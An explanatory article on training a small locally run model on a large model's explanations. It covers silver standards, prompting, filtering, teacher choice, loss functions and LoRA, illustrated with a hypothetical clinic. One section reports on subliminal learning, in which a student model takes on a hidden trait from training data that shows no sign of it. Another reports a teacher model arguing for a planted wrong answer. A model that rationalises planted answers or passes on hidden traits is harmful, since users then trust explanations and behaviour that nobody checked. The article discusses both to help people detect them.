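# Training a small, locally run model on a large model's explanations: method, privacy and quality

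## What does it mean to distil explanations, and what is a silver standard?

Distilling explanations means having a large language model write explanations for many cases of one kind, then training a much smaller model on them until it can write similar ones by itself. The small model can run on a workstation or even a laptop, so an organisation can use it on confidential data without sending the data to anyone. Most of the evidence on the method comes from medicine, education and recruitment, where records are sensitive and people often want to know the reason for a decision.

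A hypothetical clinic receives several hundred referral letters a week, some marked "urgent". The staff would like a two-sentence explanation beside each mark, such as "The patient has had trouble swallowing for six weeks and has lost seven kilograms. Together these meet the criteria for an appointment within a fortnight." A leading commercial model could probably write these explanations well, but it runs only on its owner's machines, and the clinic is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company.

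So the clinic gathers letters that it is allowed to share, such as ones its staff invented. It sends a few thousand of them to the commercial model, asks for a two-sentence explanation of each, and stores the replies. It then downloads a small model, trains it on the pairs of letter and explanation, and installs it on a server in the building. After that, the small model handles the real letters and the clinic no longer uses the commercial one.

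The large model in this plan is the *teacher* and the small one is the *student*. *Distillation* trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) uses "mentor" and "mentee" instead, to avoid confusing the models with people in a classroom. The clinic can download its student because the student is an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone may copy and run within the terms of its licence. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. Some papers use that word only for training on human-made examples and say "distillation" when a machine made them, but the training procedure is much the same.

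Serving a model of 175 billion parameters takes at least 350 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023). The student that Pan and colleagues describe is a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 with an effective size of two billion parameters. It takes up about 3.6 gigabytes on disk and peaks near 4.1 gigabytes of memory while it runs, so a clinic could put it on a machine it already owns.

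### Gold and silver standards

Nobody at the clinic has written a correct explanation for each of those few thousand letters, so the student learns from whatever the teacher produced. The teacher's explanations form a *silver standard*, which is a set of reference answers that a machine or a rule made and that users accept without an expert reviewing each one. A *gold standard* consists of reference answers that qualified people wrote or checked.

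The term "silver standard" comes from biomedical text annotation around 2010. Researchers needed large collections of scientific abstracts with every disease, gene and species marked, to train and test software. Marking them by hand was slow and costly. In *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2010) instead ran annotation programs from four research groups over 150,000 abstracts and kept a mark wherever at least two programs agreed on nearly the same stretch of text.

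A few months later, Hahn, Tomanek and colleagues (2010) compared the two standards in *A Proposal for a Configurable Silver Standard*. Gold annotation is trustworthy but expensive, slow and small in quantity, while silver is cheap, fast and plentiful but its validity still has to be tested by experiment. In their experiment, a biologist marked the gene and protein names in 3,236 abstracts, and five programs marked the same abstracts. The best single program reached an F-score of 72%, which combines precision (the share of its marks that were right) with recall (the share of the true names that it found). Pooling every mark that any of the programs made raised the score to 76%. Requiring four of the five to agree raised precision to 99% but cut recall to 17%.

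A system can also look better than it is when it is tested against the silver standard it learned from. *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011) describes a follow-up contest in which two systems trained on the silver corpus reproduced its annotations with an F-score of about 85%, better than any of the programs that had created it. That score measures how well a system copies the corpus, so a system earned credit for repeating the corpus's errors.

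Today a silver standard is usually a set of labels from a single large model, which is simpler but weaker in one respect, since no second program has to agree. The closest existing project to the clinic's plan is *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026), in which a Stanford team trained small models to find names, dates and other identifying details in medical notes. For the gold standard, a language model proposed marks, two trained people reviewed each note, and a senior annotator settled the disagreements, producing 1,381 notes. For the silver standard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked about 13,000 notes on its own. The small models learned only from the silver notes, and the team tested them on the gold notes. Averaged over nine kinds of identifier, Gemini found 90% of those present and the best small model found 81%. Place names were the hardest to find. None of the four large models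 the team tried found more than 66% of them, and the small model found 55%. A small model has little chance of learning to spot details that the large model left unmarked in its training notes.

Explanations are harder to mark right or wrong than place names, but the same problem arises. In *Narrowing the Gap*, Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 40,000 explanations of errors in beginners' programs, as training material for three open-weight student models. GPT-4.1 also explained 100 other errors using the same prompt, and experienced staff from introductory programming courses judged 92% of these explanations technically correct. If that rate held for the training set, roughly 3,000 of the 40,000 explanations contained a mistake. This error rate may be tolerable, because most university departments could not have written 40,000 explanations by hand,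 and a student model does not necessarily pick up every scattered error in its training material. Errors that the teacher model makes consistently are more worrying, because the student can learn them as a pattern.

Silver labels need not come from a language model, and one of the clearer measurements of their quality concerns labels that came from a hospital's own records. Miao, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contraceptive switching rationales from real world clinical notes*, wanted to know which contraceptive a patient had stopped, which one had replaced it, and why. For most of their notes they had no human annotation, so they took the start and stop labels from the structured medication orders. For 93 notes they could compare these labels with the judgement of a clinical reviewer. They used Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two labellers would reach by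 luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and guessing gives 0. The silver labels scored 0.585 for the drug started and 0.217 for the drug stopped.

The second figure is poor for several reasons. A patient may get a prescription at another facility, and a doctor may never enter a stop date. Some visits produce a medication order that the note doesn't discuss. The software that removed patients' names had also deleted some contraceptive brand names, because brands such as Camila and Heather are also people's names. When the team dropped the notes in which the reviewer found no relevant contraceptive, kappa rose to 0.960 for starting and 0.644 for stopping. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from pairing a record with a note that did not mention the drug. Only a human reader could identify those notes, so removing them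 took some of the labour that the silver labels had saved.

Bad reference answers also distort a good model's score. In the same study, GPT-4's F-score for identifying stopped drugs was 0.88 against the reviewer's annotations and 0.439 against the silver labels for the remaining notes. The comparison is rough because the two sets of notes differ, but agreement between the record and the reviewer was low (kappa 0.217), so most of the drop probably comes from errors in the labels.

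### What an explanation can be about

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) quotes a formula in which someone explains something to someone, and its review separates datasets that explain a decision about a label from datasets that explain events in the world. For distillation, it helps to divide what is being explained slightly differently, into an object outside any model, another system's prediction, and the model's own answer.

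The C code that Lee Solano and colleagues collected from pupils fails for reasons that don't depend on any language model. An instructor can therefore check an explanation by reading the code, repairing the line it identifies as faulty, and running the program again. The check is the same whether the teacher model, the student model or a person wrote the explanation.

Pan and colleagues have a language model explain a statistical model's estimate about a pupil. A standard technique splits the estimate into a baseline plus a contribution from each characteristic. In one of their illustrations, a predicted 0.31 chance of enrolling in college consists of a baseline of 0.23, plus 0.09 for strong earlier results in mathematics, minus 0.02 for low family income, plus 0.01 that the method leaves unexplained. The language model puts this sum into words. If its explanation for a parent states that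 low family income raised the estimate, a short program can catch the error by comparing the text with the sum. Pan and colleagues cite an audit of credit-scoring explanations in which language models made this kind of error, reversing the direction of contributions given in their prompts. The comparison only checks that the text matches the sum, and the estimate may still be wrong about the pupil.

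When a model explains its own answer, there is much less to check the explanation against. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) trained student models to answer multiple-choice common-sense questions and explain their choices. A reader can check whether the answer is right and whether the explanation makes sense (its plausibility). It is harder to check whether the explanation gives the reasons that produced the answer (its faithfulness), because the model's computation doesn't come with a written account. The team's training data shows how loose the connection between an explanation and those reasons can be. The teacher model received each question with the correct answer and was told to explain it. For one of the training methods, it received a wrong answer instead and wrote an explanation supporting it.

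The clinic's request could fall under any of these headings, because "why was this referral marked urgent?" doesn't specify who or what marked it. If a nurse did it from a written list of criteria, the letter and the list both exist outside the model, and the nurse can confirm or correct the explanation. If a scoring program did it, the clinic can compare the explanation with the program's calculation, if the program shows it. If the student itself reads the letter, decides that the referral is urgent and then explains the decision, the staff can check the facts in the explanation against the letter, but they can't tell from the explanation whether those facts led to the decision. The three systems might print identical sentences, so the clinic should decide which one it is building before it collects any training examples.

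### From output probabilities to written reasons

Early distillation trained small models on the numerical outputs of larger ones. Rich Caruana and colleagues showed that a single small model could learn what a large group of models had learned, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) later named the general method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A picture of a BMW is much more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot, though both are very unlikely, and the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain that information. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146, but the small one made only 74 after training to match the large one's probabilities. In 2022 several groups began training students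 on written reasons instead. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, fine-tuned a student on step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM, a model of 540 billion parameters, and the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 8.11% to 21.99%. The clinic follows the method in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), which generates reasoning with a large model, filters it, and fine-tunes a small model on what remains. The next year Hsieh and colleagues trained students to produce the label and the reason as separate tasks, and a student of 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM on one benchmark using 80% of the available training examples. Written reasons also suit a teacher that outsiders can only query, since training on them requires only the teacher's text. In most of this early work, however, the reasons were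 a means to better answers. *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better* (2022) was unusual in also having people rate the student's explanations, and they found them to be of high quality even compared with those of the much larger GPT-3.

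## How are a large model's explanations turned into training data?

To make several thousand pairs of letters and explanations, the clinic has to choose the letters, write a prompt, decide how many explanations to request per letter, discard bad explanations and hold some letters back for testing. The hardest choice is whether to tell the large model the right answer.

### Choosing inputs and writing the prompt

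The training inputs should resemble those the student will handle later, including the awkward cases. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a student of 0.6 billion parameters to summarise and label news articles, using a larger model's output on 401 articles. A panel of three judge models found 79% of the student's summaries of full-length articles true to the source. For excerpts of 1,200 characters or fewer, the figure fell to 55% because the student invented details to fill the gaps. One summary described a presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", which had no basis in the article. A clinic that sometimes receives three-line letters should include plenty of them, each with an explanation that adds nothing to the letter. If any of the letters are real, staff must remove identifying details before sending them to the large model.

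Near-duplicate examples add little to the training data, and wrong labels do harm. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) collected 252,507 explanations for 34 Chinese-language datasets, covering tasks such as deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. They removed duplicates and grouped texts of similar meaning to pick representative ones. Before requesting any explanations, they had three commercial models vote on each label, and a person reviewed every label that the vote contradicted.

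A project may not need this many examples. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) trained students to summarise court opinions and got most of the improvement from about ten examples. An untrained student can already summarise to some extent, so a less familiar task may need more than ten. Still, a clinic can run a small trial before it pays for thousands of explanations.

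Shi and colleagues also tested the wording of the prompt. Two people scored 100 explanations from different prompts for conciseness, completeness, logic, variety and grounding (whether every statement can be traced to the input). Including the correct label in the prompt clearly improved the explanations. Adding sample explanations made them wordier and more alike. Spelling out the criteria for each label made them more complete and better grounded, though less varied. The clinic's written criteria for "urgent" therefore belong in its prompt.

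The prompt should also set a fixed format, so that a program can separate the explanation from the answer. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the right answer to a yes-or-no question and asked it to justify that answer in two to five sentences. The prompt banned "yes", "no", "true", "false" and their synonyms from the explanation and required a fixed marker at the end. Without this ban, a teacher can pad an explanation by restating the answer.

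### Should the teacher see the right answer?

A teacher that has to find the answer itself will sometimes explain a wrong one. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a teacher answered 76.5% of 298 difficult clinical cases correctly, so nearly a quarter of its explanations would have supported a wrong answer. Supplying the correct answer avoids this. It also leaves the teacher with only the explanation to write, which Shi and colleagues think is why supplying the answer improved quality.

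A teacher model that is given an answer to explain may justify it even if it is wrong. *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting a randomly chosen wrong answer in the teacher's prompt. The teacher gave the planted answer on 59.1% of 44 science questions, against about 13% expected by chance, and on 62.5% of 40 biology questions. In one case it argued for the planted option, A, and ruled out the rest, including the correct option, C. The teacher had only 1.7 billion parameters and the samples were small, so the rate for a large commercial model could be quite different. Larger models sometimes reject a label in their prompt, as in the mental-health projects described below.

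Giving the teacher the correct label seems to change its explanations little when it would have been right anyway. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared the same teacher's explanations of persuasiveness judgements with and without the correct label, and found them about 92% similar on automatic measures of meaning. However, the comparison covered only cases that the teacher had judged correctly without the label, and the teacher is more likely to invent a justification in cases it misjudged.

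Knowing the answer doesn't reliably improve the reasoning either. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four recent commercial models logic, mathematics and reading problems with and without the correct answer. All four models reasoned better with the answer on one dataset of common-sense questions, but the answer didn't consistently help elsewhere. It also made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons of how well the models spotted faulty steps in existing solutions. These results don't quite contradict Shi and colleagues, who used human raters and easier tasks, where an explanation mostly has to point to the relevant words in a text.

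Jiang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to answer 10,178 medical exam questions without the answer key and kept the explanations that reached the correct answer. They showed the model the answer and asked it to reason towards it only when it could not produce enough correct explanations. This second step produced 870 (4.3%) of the 20,356 explanations.

Those 870 explanations did disproportionate harm. After training, the student, an open-weight model of eight billion parameters called Qwen3-8B, answered more questions correctly, but a judge model flagged a factual error in 50.3% of its reasoning steps, up from 30.6%. Two clinical experts who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them found a rise of about 13 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues then trained another student without the 870 explanations and compared both on the same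 500 questions. Averaged over questions, the rise in errors shrank from 16.0 percentage points to 11.8. About 4% of the training data therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the rise, and the rest had some other cause.

Dropping such cases is also a problem, because they are the hardest ones for the teacher and the student would then train on an easier mix than it will be given in use. A nurse at the clinic could write those explanations instead, as there should be few of them.

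Whether the teacher should see the mark also depends on what the student will receive in use. If nurses mark the letters and the student only explains the marks, the teacher should see them too. The clinic can reduce the risk of wrong marks by checking them before it requests explanations. If the student has to decide on urgency without a mark, explanations written to justify a known mark would teach it to rationalise. The clinic should then hide the mark from the teacher and use it afterwards to check the teacher's answer.

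### Sampling, filtering and test data

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so repeating a request gives almost the same text. Higher values give more variety and more mistakes. Jiang and colleagues used 0.7 and collected two explanations per question. Elaraby and colleagues also used 0.7, and limited each choice to the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability.

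Comparing several attempts at the same input can also expose errors. Ling and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.0 and built one solution from the steps that recurred. They assumed that correct steps tend to recur and wrong ones tend to vary. This method would not catch a mistake that the teacher makes in every attempt.

Filtering usually starts with a program that drops malformed replies, which is how Chaganti lost six of 500 articles. The program then compares each reply's final answer with the known one. This catches explanations that reach a wrong answer, but it can't detect a false statement in an explanation that reaches the right one.

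How much an error in an explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 pieces of model reasoning that contained an error but still reached the right answer. Eight errors were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the result. Only two of the 24 pieces lacked a valid argument for the answer. That is reassuring for someone who only wants the answer, but a patient or a nurse also reads the side claims.

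In medicine, explanations that reach the correct answer often contain false claims. Jiang and colleagues examined the 784 questions that their student answered correctly both before and after training. The judge flagged 22.1% of the steps before training and 37.5% after. In one example, the student chose the right option but confused a kidney's impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. A filter that checks only the answer would have kept that explanation, because choosing correctly among four options is very weak evidence that the physiology is right. Training did not raise the error rate where the explanation was short and closely tied to the answer, as in a set of school science questions.

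The clinic therefore needs to check the explanations themselves. A program can confirm that each number in an explanation appears in the letter, and a nurse can read a random sample. Some projects also have a model criticise and revise each explanation before training.

The clinic should set its test letters aside before it writes the prompt, and keep them out of the prompt's examples. It should put all letters about the same patient in either the training set or the test set, or the student may be tested on a case it has partly seen. If the training letters are invented, the test letters should be real ones that stay in the building, because otherwise a good score only shows that the student can explain invented letters.

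### MentaLLaMA and MentalGLM

One of the best-documented projects of this kind is MentaLLaMA, a family of models that look for signs of mental illness in social media posts and explain their conclusions. Yang, Xie and colleagues first described it in *MentaLLaMA* (2023) and published the final version in 2024. The teacher was ChatGPT and the students were versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, both now several generations old.

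The team gathered ten existing datasets covering eight tasks, such as detecting depression or identifying the cause of someone's stress. The posts had labels but no explanations. Experts wrote an instruction and 35 sample explanations for each dataset. Each prompt contained the instruction, two sample explanations for every possible label, the post and its label. ChatGPT replied with the label followed by its reasoning, and the team collected 105,000 examples.

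ChatGPT agreed with more than 90% of the labels in seven of the ten datasets, but with fewer than 70% in a Twitter dataset called T-SID. Experts then checked the disputed cases and rewrote the label or the explanation where necessary. A teacher model's disagreements are useful because they show experts which labels are doubtful, so checking takes little of their time.

The labels in T-SID were weak because an automatic procedure had derived them from groups of online forums, without anyone reading each post. The team lists two other datasets as weakly labelled, and together the three supply more than half of the 105,000 examples. Hengle, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) object to such labels in *Still Not Quite There!* because people post many kinds of things in mental-health forums, including general advice, so the forum is a poor guide to any particular post. Judging posts individually is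 hard too. When two psychologists read the same posts, their agreement (kappa) was 0.62 for depression and 0.44 for anxiety. ChatGPT may well have written fluent explanations for many labels that a psychologist would dispute.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations matched their labels by training a small classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. It scored above 93% on every dataset. This shows that the explanations clearly supported their labels, but the test is easy to pass because an explanation can reveal the label just by naming the condition. The test also doesn't measure whether the evidence in the explanation appears in the post.

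They assessed quality with an automatic measure of how closely the explanations resembled the experts'. Prompts with sample explanations scored higher than prompts without them, whereas Shi and colleagues had found that samples made explanations wordier and more uniform. Both results can be right, because the samples came from the same 350 expert explanations that served as the reference, so copying the experts' manner would raise the score. Three doctoral students in quantitative psychology also rated 200 explanations from 0 to 3. Most scored above 2.5 for consistency with the label and above 2 for reliability.

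The team then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 72,000 of the examples. The larger student model predicted labels better than ChatGPT on nine of the ten test sets, even when ChatGPT had sample explanations in its prompt. On T-SID, the student scored 75 and ChatGPT scored 44. The student could outperform ChatGPT because it learned the labels from the datasets and only the explanations from ChatGPT. Part of the gain on T-SID may come from learning how that dataset assigns its labels.

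The doctoral students then rated 200 of the small model's explanations. The model came close to ChatGPT on consistency and reliability but scored much lower on "professionality", meaning whether the evidence makes sense to a psychologist.

In *MentalGLM Series*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) followed the same plan for Chinese social media, and Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2025) published the final version at a conference. Experts wrote 78 sample explanations, and GPT-4, the teacher, wrote the rest of a set of about 9,000. Experts then corrected the cases in which its explanation contradicted the label. The student, a nine-billion-parameter GLM-4 model, trained first on a translated part of the MentaLLaMA data and then on the Chinese examples.

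Experts rated 100 of the student's explanations and 100 of GPT-4's, again from 0 to 3. The student scored higher for reliability (2.57 against 2.3) and slightly lower for professionality (1.92 against 2.03). The explanations came from different posts, so small gaps are weak evidence of a difference in quality, but the student's weakness in professional content matches MentaLLaMA's.

Zhai and colleagues also tried the student model on 298 sentences written by 50 patients in a hospital depression ward. For privacy reasons, they could not send these to GPT-4, which is the situation local models are meant for. The task was to sort each sentence by the part it played in the patient's thinking, such as the triggering event or the emotional response. The student's F-score was 69, down from 81 on social media posts but above the 45 of the best untrained open-weight model. This is some evidence that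 a student trained on other data can be useful on confidential records.

### Building references with a few people and a judge

*Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) turns logical rules that software has extracted from large databases into plain English. For example, a good explanation of a rule linking a type of accommodation to a price range is "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range." The two mental-health projects started with labelled data, but *Rule2Text* started without any reference explanations and built them from a small amount of human work and an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output.

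Three trained annotators scored explanations of 100 rules from 1 to 5 for correctness. Including sample explanations in the prompt made no significant difference. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, stating what kind of thing each variable stood for raised the average score from 3.94 to 4.21. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 4.67 and became the teacher.

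Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged the explanations. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li had tested whether it favoured its own writing and found no sign that it did. It answered specific questions, such as whether every variable in the rule appeared in the explanation, and scored each explanation three times. Its ranking of the explanations agreed fairly well with the annotators' (a correlation of 0.69), but its scores agreed less well (0.59 on a measure that allows for chance). High-scoring explanations went straight into the training material, and people examined and corrected the low-scoring ones.

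This produced 500 rule-explanation pairs for Freebase, a general database, and 500 for a biomedical one. In each set, 400 pairs were for training, 50 for tuning the settings and 50 for testing. The pairs that people had scored were used only for tuning and testing, which is sensible because errors in a test set distort every result. After training, Zephyr, an open-weight student model with seven billion parameters, matched the reference explanations much more closely. On the biomedical rules, one measure of word overlap rose from 0.02 to 0.78.

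Part of this rise is a change of style, because word overlap increases when a student adopts Gemini's phrasing. The result is also limited because the judge was compared with annotators only on Freebase rules, although the largest gains came on biomedical rules. The clinic could still divide the work the same way, with nurses scoring 100 explanations, a model scoring the rest, and nurses reading the ones the model scored low.

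### Which teacher should write the explanations?

Two studies from 2026 suggest testing whether the strongest model available is the best teacher, rather than assuming it is. Neither involved explanations. Chaganti's student models summarised and labelled news articles, and those of Elaraby and colleagues summarised court opinions.

Chaganti trained the same student with three teachers. Two had eight billion parameters, and one of these was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The third was a 120-billion-parameter model run by a commercial service, which added its own synthetic examples. The judge panel scored the summaries on a checklist, and Chaganti measured label accuracy against the panel's majority view.

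| Teacher | Student's summary score | Label accuracy | Short articles summarised truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 8 billion | 75.1 | 55.3 | 55% |
| Non-reasoning model, 8 billion | 56.9 | 57.8 | 74% |
| Commercial service, 120 billion | 71.0 | 66.3 | 36% |
| None (untrained student) | 56.3 | 47.9 | 64% |

The student gained almost 19 points on summaries when trained on only the reasoning model's final output, and nothing when trained with the non-reasoning teacher. The reasoning teacher's own summaries had scored 88.6 and the other teacher's 68.8, a similar gap. Chaganti tested only one teacher of each kind, so something other than reasoning could explain the difference. The largest teacher gave the best labels and the least truthful summaries of short articles, though only 22 articles were short. A clinic that cares most about avoiding invented details might therefore choose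 a different teacher than a clinic that cares most about style.

Elaraby and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, as teachers for summarizing legal cases. They scored each summary by the share of the case's key arguments, as marked by legal experts, that it covered. The two teachers scored nearly the same, 0.742 and 0.738, but an eight-billion-parameter student reached 0.78 after training on Qwen's summaries and 0.74 after training on GPT-5-mini's. Training the same student on summaries by human experts lowered its score from 0.66 to 0.53, although expert summaries helped the smallest student.

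Elaraby and colleagues suspect that a student learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself, which would favour a teacher from the same model family and put human experts at a disadvantage. They tested only Qwen students, so this remains a guess. Their result shows that a teacher's own score can be a poor guide to how well it teaches. Since about ten examples gave useful gains, the clinic could train a trial student on explanations from each of two or three teachers and compare the students on held-out letters.

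### What else passes to the student?

Besides copying its teacher's consistent mistakes, a student can make mistakes of its own. In the medical experiment, the judge flagged 17.3% of the teacher's steps and 50.3% of the student's. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. The clinic should therefore check its student's explanations as well as the training set.

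A student can also pick up traits that aren't visible in the teacher's text. In 2025 experiments described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists contained no reference to cats, yet a student trained on them sometimes took on the obsession and began its replies with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a smaller open-weight Qwen model. Another group later found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

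A filter that reads the training examples can't remove a trait of this kind, because the examples show no sign of it. In the original experiments, the effect did not appear when teacher and student started from different base models, so it is less of a concern for a clinic that trains an open-weight student on an unrelated commercial model's text. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. That would still leave small local projects at risk, since many of them use LoRA, including MentalGLM and the medical, legal and news studies above. A clinic can look for unwanted traits by asking the student the same questions, unrelated to its task, before and after training and comparing the replies.

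## How does the small model learn from the explanations?

The clinic now has a few thousand letters, each paired with the teacher's explanation. A training program takes the pairs in small batches, measures how unlikely the student was to write each explanation, and adjusts the student's parameters to make those explanations a little more likely. After one or two passes through the pairs, the student should write similar explanations for new letters.

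### The loss

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The training program supplies the letter and the beginning of the teacher's explanation, then looks up the probability, q, that the student gave to the teacher's next token. It repeats this for every token in the explanation and adds up the negative logarithms:

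loss = −[log q(token 1 | letter) + log q(token 2 | letter, token 1) + … + log q(token n | letter, tokens 1 to n−1)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 nats, one at 0.5 adds 0.693, and one at 0.01 adds 4.605, so tokens with low probabilities dominate the sum. The program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

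In the standard method, as *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the program masks the prompt's tokens, so the sum covers only the explanation. The student still reads the letter, but training doesn't reward it for predicting the letter's wording, since the clinic doesn't need a model that writes referral letters.

Suppose that one letter supports two readings. When the clinic samples the teacher repeatedly, 80% of its explanations name cause A and 20% name cause B. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The student's average loss over many samples is

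−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The right-hand side comes from adding and subtracting the same quantity, Σ p log p. Its first term is the teacher's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the teacher is and does not change as the student trains. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from teacher to student. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Lowering the average loss therefore moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the program never has access to the teacher's probabilities.

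In the example, the entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.500 nats. The table gives the expected loss for three possible students.

| Student's probability for cause A | Expected loss (nats) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 99% | 0.929 | 0.429 |

An undecided student does worse than one that matches the teacher, and an overconfident student does worse still, because its loss is very high whenever a sample names cause B. Even a good student's loss doesn't fall to zero on new letters, so the clinic shouldn't wait for that. The same calculation applies to whole explanations, with each possible text in place of "A" or "B". The loss doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, so even if cause B is correct, the student gets the lowest loss by naming A four times out of five, as the teacher does.

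### What a text-only teacher withholds

A commercial model that returns only text gives one explanation naming either A or B, without the 80% and 20% probabilities. Even if the clinic pays for five explanations of the letter, all five will name A about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At temperature zero the teacher names A every time, so the best-scoring student is certain of A. The student partly makes up for this by averaging over similar letters, but rare cases have few of them.

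Probabilities carry more information per request than text alone, as in the example of the BMW and the garbage truck. But in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) trained on text alone, partly because commercial fine-tuning services accept nothing else. Their teacher was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and their students had 8 and 70 billion. On some datasets, the students matched or beat the teacher's accuracy without special prompting. The researchers gave the teacher a long, carefully worded prompt but trained the students with a short one, so that the students learned to produce the better output without the extra instructions. The clinic could likewise put its criteria for urgency in the teacher's prompt and give the student only a one-line instruction.

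Even an open-weight teacher's probabilities can be hard to use. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models may split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't correspond.

### Training on modest hardware

Training a model takes more memory than running it. A standard optimiser stores two running averages for every parameter it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square, so training a model with billions of parameters quickly fills a graphics card. *LoRA* (2021) avoids most of this extra memory use by training only a small addition to each large matrix of parameters.

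For an input x, an adapted layer with a frozen matrix W computes Wx + (α/r)BAx instead of Wx. B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and α is a fixed scaling number. The *rank* r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how many independent directions the change can take. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 4,194,304 entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 16 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 65,536, or about 1.6% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for this count, r × (inputs + outputs), and notes that training memory then depends on the size of the adapters rather than the size of the model.

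How much worse LoRA does than full fine-tuning depends on the task. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports about a thousand training runs on nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons of loss on held-out data, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training only 3% to 13% of the parameters. LoRA needed a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of about 0.001, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A clinic that copies its settings from a guide to full fine-tuning could easily conclude, wrongly, that LoRA doesn't work.

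Other studies are less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews work showing that some early reports of equal quality had chosen the best version of a model and scored it on the same data. With separate data and repeated runs, LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) found a much larger gap when an eight-billion-parameter student had to learn to guide a customer through a multi-step procedure. For insurance claims, a judge model gave the LoRA student 2.10 for completing the task and the fully trained one 4.47, and raising the rank from 32 to 128 closed little of the gap. A two-sentence explanation of one letter is much simpler than an insurance claim, so LoRA is a reasonable starting point for the clinic. If the student has to work through a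 long list of criteria in order, full fine-tuning is worth trying.

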